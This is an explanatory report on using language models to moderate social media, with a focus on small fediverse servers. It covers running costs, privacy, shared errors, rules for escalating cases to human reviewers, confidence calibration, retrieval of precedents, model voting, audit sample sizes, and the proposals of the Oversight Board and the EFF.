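Felix Hlatky, Mastodon's executive director, estimated at a conference in early 2026 that the fediverse has about 30,000 active servers and said that all of them fall under the exemption by default. Connected Places, which reported the remark, points out that the Digital Services Act gets much of its force from special duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a network of small servers may never contain one. Governments then have no single company to pressure, which protects users from political interference but also leaves regulators with no one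 they can order to fix a problem.

Extending the full duties to every server would probably force many of them to close, since a volunteer cannot run a complaints department. Rozenshtein considers direct regulation, antitrust enforcement, and liability shields that protect administrators from lawsuits over what users post. Van Rijnswou and Verboom doubt that regulators will focus on relatively small services, but advise administrators of these services to be transparent about moderation whatever the law requires.

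### What a language model could do for volunteers

An LLM suits a federated network because each community can put its own rules in the prompt. Riverside's model can allow quoted slurs even if Haven's does not, whereas servers that shared a classifier would all have to accept one definition of abuse. A model could also sort reports overnight, draft the reasons that Article 17 requires and translate complaints from users on foreign servers.

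La Cava and Tagarelli, whose work Chou and colleagues summarise, collected the rules of 508 Mastodon servers and 100 posts from each. They had six small downloadable models grade how well the posts followed the rules, justify the grades and suggest improvements. The results were positive, but the models judged only posts that the researchers had gathered. No user lost a post or appealed, so the test could not show how a community would respond.

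*DeTox-Fed* (2026) considers a different way of adapting to local norms. Each server's moderators label a few of their own conversations as toxic or harmless, and an LLM receives these as examples. The researchers compare this with their own system, in which servers jointly train a detector, and acknowledge that the LLM is simpler to set up because it needs no training. But the examples can also pass on a team's bad habits. If Haven's moderators have been harsher with newcomers than with their friends, the model will learn to be harsher with newcomers too.

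Training a model on a community's past decisions may work better than a prompt alone. Chou and colleagues describe research by Zhan and others on 15 Reddit communities, in which small models trained on moderators' decisions were about 73 to 78 percent accurate and beat larger models without that training by 11.5 percent on average. But the experiment used thousands of removed comments, and a server with a few hundred members may not remove that many in a decade.

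Ready-made tools would help most volunteers more than another experiment would. IFTAS says in *It's Not Just Mastodon* (2025) that it has worked with several projects that build them, including Bonfire's Federated Moderation Toolkit, a task force on safety in ActivityPub, and ROOST, a non-profit that develops free, open-source safety software. Shared tools could let a small team use a model without building its own system for reports, notices and logs.

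### Could a small server afford one?

Language models can now run outside a data centre. The three downloadable models that Chou and colleagues tested need only a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They caught 81 to 97 percent of violations, and the four proprietary models caught 72 to 98 percent, depending on the type of violation and whose judgement counted as correct. The study did not measure running costs. If a model takes five seconds per post on a computer that uses 500 watts, and electricity costs 0.30 euros per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 1,000 posts would cost about 0.21 euros.

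| What the model reads | Posts a day | Computing time a day | Electricity a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reported posts | 200 | 17 minutes | 1 euro |
| Everything the server's members write | 2,000 | 2.8 hours | 13 euros |
| Everything that arrives from other servers too | 100,000 | 139 hours | 625 euros |

The last option would need six such computers working around the clock. Processing several posts at once would reduce the time, perhaps greatly, but the hardware would still cost more than the electricity for a lightly used model. On a federated network, most of what a server displays may come from other servers. Volunteers can therefore probably afford a model that reviews reports, but not one that reads every post.

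Somebody also has to maintain the system and deal with its failures. In the rudeness test, OpenAI's small gpt-oss model exceeded the researchers' length limit when answering on 43 posts, which they left out. A live server would have to send such posts to a person.

### What a community might lose

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues argue against handing community moderation to a prompt. They doubt that a prompt can guarantee how a model behaves, and they argue that moderation teaches volunteers about their own community. A moderator who reads reports notices that a joke has turned cruel or that an old rule no longer fits, and the team discusses it and changes the rule. Volunteers don't learn these things if a model handles the reports.

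Administrators may gradually change their rules to ones the model can apply. Haven might have a rule such as "Give people who are upset the benefit of the doubt". If the model applies it erratically, the administrators will be tempted to replace it with a list of banned words. Each change like this makes decisions more predictable, but the community ends up with rules that suit the software. When the model's maker releases a new version, the rules may have to change again.

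Neumann and colleagues also argue that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, so it should only assist people or supplement their discussions. They report no experiment measuring how quickly moderators lose knowledge or how far rules drift. Their argument is persuasive for a server that automates everything, but less so for one where volunteers are already too exhausted to discuss their rules. A model that clears obvious cases might give those volunteers time for that discussion. If they see only the model's hardest cases, though, they may lose touch with ordinary life on the server, so it would be worth also reading a random sample of its easy decisions.

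### Privacy and shared mistakes

A server that sends posts to a commercial model discloses the words of its members, and of people on other servers who never agreed to its terms, to another company. This is most serious for posts that an author has limited to followers and for private messages that someone reports. Running a model on the server's own computer avoids the problem. Administrators who can't do that can at least limit what they send. When Chou and colleagues used commercial models, they supplied only the text of each post, without names or profile pictures.

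Public posts raise less concern, but users may still not expect a vendor to process them. Bluesky sends every uploaded image and video to a company called Hive for assessment. Bluesky says that neither company keeps the images or uses them to train generative AI.

If thousands of servers adopted the same model, they would also share its mistakes. Suppose Riverside and two other servers have the same rule, and each has a human moderator who would wrongly remove a particular kind of post 10 percent of the time:

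> three moderators who err independently: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent chance that all three remove the post
>
> three servers with one model that makes the same error everywhere: 10 percent

The author is 100 times as likely to lose the post on all three. Federated networks answer unfair moderation largely by letting people leave for a server that treats them better. Leaving doesn't help her if the next server's model misreads her dialect in the same way, even though different people run that server and write its rules. Servers could use different models, which often disagree on individual posts, but volunteers will tend to choose whichever model comes with the easiest tool. IFTAS sees a related danger that a few providers will take control of the infrastructure as more moderation tools become centralised.

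### What should consistency mean when rules differ?

Haven and Riverside are supposed to reach different decisions about the bus post because their members chose different rules. A model that made them agree would erase that difference. A fair test therefore has to compare each server's decisions with its own rules as well as with other servers' decisions.

Within one server, similar posts should get the same decision, as when two members quote the same slur. If two servers have the same rule, different decisions need an explanation, such as local context that only one moderator knew. If their rules differ, decisions should differ on posts that the rules treat differently and match on the rest. A tester could give a model 100 posts that Riverside allows and Haven bans, run each post under both servers' prompts, and count how often the model changes its answer, which ideally would be all 100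 times.

The models that Zhang, Peng and Loftin tested often failed to change their answers in this way. A model with that fault would shift moderation in thousands of communities towards its default standard of acceptable speech, while each community's page still displayed that community's own rules.

Servers with different content rules can still agree on how to enforce them. Each could tell authors when it removes their posts, name the rule it applied and offer a review by someone who took no part in the decision. Haven could still ban slurs under such an agreement, and Openfield could still allow them.

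### Who could hear an appeal?

A shared appeals body could take several forms, but it could bind only the servers that had agreed to accept its decisions, because no authority governs the whole network.

| Design | Who decides | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | The administrators of the two servers | Fast, and they know their members | Depends on personal relations |
| Exchange panel | Volunteers from servers outside the dispute | Independent of both sides | More unpaid work |
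| Blocklist review | The list's maintainers, or a panel they appoint | One correction can reach every subscriber | Maintainers may be judging themselves |
| Professional body | Paid reviewers | Expertise and continuity | Somebody has to pay |

The out-of-court bodies under the Digital Services Act resemble the last design, but they charge the platform when the user wins, and a volunteer could not afford many of these fees. An exchange panel looks more realistic. If 100 servers each sent it two appeals a month, and three reviewers spent 20 minutes each on every appeal, the work would take 200 hours a month, or two hours per server.

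A language model could save reviewers time by translating posts, collecting the relevant rules and setting out the arguments for both sides. It should not be the same model that made the original decision. The reviewers would also need the post and a record of why the moderator acted, which a small server may not have kept.

For individual posts, the panel should judge whether a server followed its own rules, even if the panel would have chosen different ones. The bus post's author would then normally lose an appeal against Haven, because Haven bans spelled-out slurs in every context. She could win if Haven had left up the same word in its own members' posts.

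Most of the people affected by a server-wide block have broken no rules, so a panel reviewing one needs to ask different questions. It could ask what Riverside's moderators had failed to do, whether Haven had warned them, and whether blocking the five harassers would have been enough. If the panel considered the block excessive, it could not force Haven to lift it, but it could publish its findings for other servers' administrators to read before they copied the block.

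## What safeguards would bring such a system up to standard?

A volunteer server and a company like Meta need much the same process for using a language model fairly, although the company can afford far more of it. For the network that hosts the bus post, the steps would be:

1. The policy team writes the public rule and the prompt together and numbers every version. The network stores the version, the model and the output with each decision.
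2. Before releasing a new version or switching models, the team runs it on posts with known answers, including quoted slurs. It then runs it on a day's real posts without acting on the results, and someone reads a sample of the decisions that changed.
3. The model acts alone only where its errors are rare and cheap to undo.
4. It passes the other cases to a person.
5. If the network removes the post, the author receives a notice with the clause, the facts, the part automation played and the way to appeal.
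6. Someone who took no part in the removal hears her appeal, with her explanation next to the post.
7. If that reviewer restores the post, the team finds out why the system removed it and corrects the rule or the prompt. It also looks for similar removals and adds the post to the tests in step 2.

### When should a person decide?

Reviewers' time is limited, so the network should spend it where it prevents the most harm. It can do this by sending a case to a person whenever:

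> chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose the model wants to remove the bus post and has a 3 percent chance of being wrong. A wrongful removal costs 50, in whatever unit the network uses, and a review costs 0.50. The expected harm is 0.03 × 50 = 1.50, three times the cost of a review, so a person decides. Dividing the cost of a review by the cost of an error gives the chance of error at which escalation starts to pay, which here is 1 percent. With other invented costs, the limit moves a long way:

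| Action | Cost of a mistake | Escalate if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 5 | 10% |
| Removal of a post | 50 | 1% |
| Permanent ban | 5,000 | 0.01% |

Hardly any platform could show that its model is wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 bans, so in practice a person would decide every ban. The rule also covers decisions to leave a post up, since missing a credible threat may do more harm than removing a joke.

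Somebody has to choose these costs. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company Zefr, tested a rule of this kind in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They based the cost of an error on the business a company loses when customers leave. By that measure, wrongly removing a user's post costs nothing if the user stays. A network that wants to treat people fairly also has to count the harm to the user.

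Bachar and colleagues trained a small second model to predict whether an LLM's decision was right, using the LLM's word probabilities and stated confidence. In a test of about 900 decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong, this predictor sent 148 cases to people, compared with 331 for the best simple confidence rule. The published costs imply that each method caught about 100 of the errors, so the predictor caught about as many with less than half the reviews.

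The reported saving, from $132 to $38, is too generous, because the cost formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. Counting it once, with an error at about $0.85 and a review at about $0.54, gives:

> with the predictor: 50 missed errors × $0.85 + 148 reviews × $0.54 ≈ $122
>
> with no reviews: 150 errors × $0.85 ≈ $127

Escalation barely reduced the total cost because a review cost almost two-thirds as much as an error. If an error cost 100 times as much as a review, as in the bus example, the same results would reduce the total by about two-thirds.

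### How far can a platform trust a model's confidence?

The escalation rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, which means 97 percent of the decisions it makes with 97 percent confidence are right. Suppose the true chance of error on the bus post is 3 percent but the model's output implies 0.5 percent. The expected harm then appears to be 0.25, less than the cost of a review, and the post comes down without anyone reviewing it.

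*Safety-Flag* measured calibration on about 1,400 texts. All six of its general-purpose models, which are mostly small and now old, were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 13 to 37 percentage points. A simple correction helps a good deal:

> corrected log-odds = original log-odds ÷ *T*

Engineers choose the constant *T* by testing the model on posts with known answers. For the most overconfident model, Llama 3.1, *T* was 9, which lowers a confidence of 99 percent to 63 percent. The correction shrank the average gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6, depending on the model.

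The correction does not change any decision, or the order in which the model ranks its decisions from most to least certain. Escalation therefore also depends on whether the least certain decisions are the wrong ones. *Safety-Flag* calculated how many errors would remain among automatic decisions if people reviewed the least certain half:

| Model | Errors in all decisions | Errors in the more certain half |
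|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

A platform using OLMo 2 would pay people to review half of all posts and still get a quarter of the rest wrong.

About half the texts in this test were harmful, whereas most posts on a real network are harmless. Llama 3.1 was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful texts but had a calibration gap of 73 points on harmless ones. A platform should therefore fit the correction to its own mix of posts and check it separately for each rule and language.

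Some vendors hide their models' word probabilities, leaving only the confidence stated in a model's answer. In *Safety-Flag*, stated confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy than the uncorrected probabilities were, but worse for identifying errors. Bachar and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised confidence and harmed calibration, so a platform that wants reasoning for its notices may have to measure confidence in a separate run.

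### Following precedents

Moderation systems, like courts, can follow earlier decisions to help them treat like cases alike. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A model extracts the most telling phrases from a post and summarises its main claim. Software then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000, discards any that are not similar enough to the new post, and assigns the most common label among the rest. If no case is close enough, a person decides.

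When the policy changes, staff relabel the cases instead of retraining a model or rewriting a prompt. The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, where a policy change had altered 10,000 labels. In the best categories, precision reached 86.8 percent and recall 90.1 percent. The company ran this test itself and covered only one subject area, but the design has an advantage for appeals because a notice could point to the earlier cases behind the decision. The person who wrote the bus post could then reply that the people in those cases were using the slur themselves.

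Precedents can also go into an LLM's prompt, with mixed results. For six large Reddit communities, Mazzoni and Failla added five similar past decisions to a prompt containing the full list of rules. The share of exactly right answers rose from 52.7 to 65.1 percent for Jev but fell from 38.1 to 36.7 percent for Laya.

A wrong decision in the library can lead to more wrong decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 65 borderline refund, warranty and similar claims. Models saw each claim with three near-identical past cases, and only the recorded outcomes of those cases were changed. When the outcomes changed from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points. With a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, the effect was still 22 points.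 The study detected no such effect in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

All six Claude and GPT models reacted to the facts of past cases shown without outcomes, but in an unhelpful way, because strong past claims made a borderline one look weak. In one example, a guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in all six runs when the past complaints were weaker, and in none when the past guests had no hot water or no water at all. A moderation model might likewise judge the same insult more leniently if the retrieved cases contain threats. A platform that uses precedents therefore has to correct the stored case after every successful appeal and test how the choice of cases affects the outcome.

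### Voting and abstaining

A platform can also let several models vote. If three models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time:

> 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and their majority vote matched those labels no better than the best single model (a kappa of 0.57 against 0.60). Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, found that well-chosen combinations of models also agreed more closely on election posts than human annotators did, but models this consistent may still be making the same mistakes.

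Voting among models has worked better for producing training labels. Kath and colleagues describe research in which classifiers trained on the majority labels of three LLMs detected media bias about as well as those trained on experts' labels.

Voting also multiplies the computing needed. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system in which nine models vote on harmful German posts. Running nine compact models at once takes 50 to 75 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 5 to 10 for one. A small server could run them one after another, but each decision would take about nine times as long.

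When repeated runs of a model disagree, abstaining is more useful than taking the majority answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran AI agents several times on the same general questions. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, which then answered 54 to 62 percent of the questions. A moderation system with a similar rule would send the cases where runs disagree to people.

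How much abstaining helps depends on the task. On Bluesky posts, Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev was at least 80 percent confident in 72 percent of its decisions, and 94 percent of those were right. On the broader test of Reddit's rules, it was that confident in 41 percent of its decisions, and only 68 percent of those were right, which is too few for any platform to automate removals.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for posts on which people disagree. They had one model judge 1,000 texts from a hate speech collection under five prompts, which stressed harm, context, community norms, free expression and law. At least four of the five verdicts matched on only 238 texts, so escalating the rest would send about three-quarters to people. Human annotators disagreed most about 127 texts on which the model gave similar reasons across prompts but reached different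 verdicts.

Wawer and Chudziak tested a method that uses reasons and verdicts to identify which of two texts had strongly divided the annotators. It was correct about 72 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for votes alone, 61 percent for the model's stated confidence and 50 percent for guessing. The improvement is modest, and they did not test the method with professional moderators.

Knowing why a case is uncertain helps determine who should handle it. Bachar and colleagues let the model answer that either the evidence or the definition was inconclusive. A post with missing context can then go to a senior reviewer, and a gap in the policy can go to the people who write it. Majumdar and colleagues found that when two models disagreed about a Bluesky post, they also tended to cite different rules, so policy writers could use a log of cited rules to find which ones overlap.

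Abstention can itself be unfair. If a model abstains more often on posts in one dialect than in others, the people who write in that dialect will wait longer for decisions, so an audit should compare waiting times as well as errors across dialects.

### How large must an audit be?

Suppose an auditor suspects that the network wrongly removes 5 percent of one group's harmless posts and 4 percent of another's. The usual standard allows a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist and demands an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. Those choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

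> posts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

Larger gaps are much easier to find:

| Error rates in the two groups | Labelled posts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 4% and 5% | about 6,700 |
| 4% and 6% | about 1,900 |
| 4% and 8% | about 550 |

If three people each spend a minute on every post, detecting the smallest gap in the table takes 670 hours of labelling for one pair of groups in one language. A large platform can easily pay for this, but a volunteer server will detect only large differences unless it combines its posts with those of other servers that use the same model and rule.

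The auditor should draw the posts at random from everything users wrote, including posts that nobody reported or appealed. People who know the dialect and the rule have to label them without seeing the model's answer. The auditor would also be wise to name the main comparisons in advance, since making 20 of them can be expected to produce about one false alarm even if the system treats everyone equally.

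Matched pairs, like the attacks on Republicans and Democrats described earlier, require less labelling because the auditor only needs to know that both posts deserve the same answer. But they cannot show how often errors affect real users, so a good audit uses both methods.

An audit should cover more than language and politics. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that opposes online antisemitism, asks for consistent enforcement regardless of how many followers an account has, and for checks on usernames, comments and audio as well as posts. A test limited to ordinary text would miss its example of a juice box emoji used to mean "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar.

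### Who could run the audit?

| Auditor | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own staff | Posts, logs, prompts and appeals, which they already have | They are judging their employer |
| An independent firm or board | The same, under a confidentiality agreement | The public has to trust its summary |
| A regulator | The same, under legal powers | It may lack technical staff |
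| Academic researchers | The prompt, the model version and permission to run test posts | They seldom see real posts or account histories |

Article 37 of the DSA already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, covering their duties under the law. To audit a language model, auditors would need to be able to rerun old decisions with the same prompt and model, which those duties do not clearly guarantee. Vendors retire models, so the platform would have to arrange continued access or keep a copy.

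The Oversight Board is unusually well placed to do some of this work because it has early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced on 1 October that the Board would draw on this access to write guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked the public how companies should route cases to people, handle appeals, moderate languages with little training data, and test and audit the models. It has not yet published its principles. However, outsiders cannot check what the Board saw, and its funding comes from Meta.

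### What the Oversight Board and the EFF propose

In March, Aswad and colleagues, the Board's co-chairs, had already called for regular audits of how a system actually performs, with people using the results to retrain it. They also wanted companies to explain how they align their models with human rights standards, and they wanted continuing independent oversight. These measures require little work per decision because an audit examines only a sample, but they do little for the woman who wrote the bus post and wants it restored.

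*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the EFF in July, makes eight recommendations. Several match the Board's, including openness about automation and regular audits for bias, especially in smaller languages and conflict zones. To show the need, York and McSherry cite leaked Meta documents from 2020, which reported that older algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. An audit of a few dozen posts would reveal an error rate that high.

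The EFF goes further. It wants automation to help human moderators without replacing them, and it wants people to decide every appeal promptly. Taken literally, the first demand would reverse much of what Meta has done since March. That demand is hard to justify for decisions that are rarely wrong and easy to undo, such as adding a warning label, because human reviewers could prevent more harm elsewhere.

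The demand for human review of appeals is easier to meet. Reviewing every appeal in the EU would take about 3,800 people, who would cost the platforms a combined 190 million euros a year, assuming 50,000 euros each. Delay is the bigger problem, because an author whose post should clearly be restored would have to wait in the same queue as everyone else. Letting a model restore posts but never refuse an appeal, as described earlier, would shorten the wait and keep the protection the EFF wants.

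The EFF also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate how platforms design their systems. That leaves room for laws on notices, appeals and audits, which concern how a platform treats people.

### Protecting reviewers without losing the review

Both organisations welcome the prospect of sparing moderators from disturbing material, but the escalation rule can have the opposite effect. Mistakes about child abuse or terrorism are the most serious, so the rule sends many of those cases to people and leaves the harmless ones to the model.

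Platforms could protect reviewers by blurring images, supplying transcripts and limiting the hours anyone spends on graphic cases, while keeping a person for every appeal. This would be better than adding the harm to reviewers to the cost of a review. If that raised the cost of reviewing a graphic video from 0.50 to 5, a 3 percent chance of an error that costs 50 would no longer justify the review, and no human would check the model's most serious accusations against users.

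Human review is worth its cost only if reviewers catch mistakes:

> value of a review = chance of error × cost of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches

In the bus example, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors prevents 1.20 of harm at a cost of 0.50. A reviewer who approves nearly everything and catches only 20 percent prevents 0.30, so the network loses money. The author also wrongly believes that someone considered her case. The German experiment with wrong AI suggestions showed that this risk is real.

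Ordinary accuracy figures will not show whether reviewers are simply approving the model's decisions. If the model is right 97 percent of the time, a reviewer who approves everything is also right 97 percent of the time. A platform can test its reviewers as it would test a second model, by adding known errors and correct decisions that look doubtful to the queue and counting how many of each the reviewers reverse.

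If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, hiring more of them to work the same way will not help. They may need to read the post before they see the model's answer, or they may need more time for each case. In 1,000 hours, a team can give 60,000 cases one minute each or 12,000 five minutes each. Better calibration makes five-minute reviews possible because the model can send reviewers fewer cases without letting more errors through.
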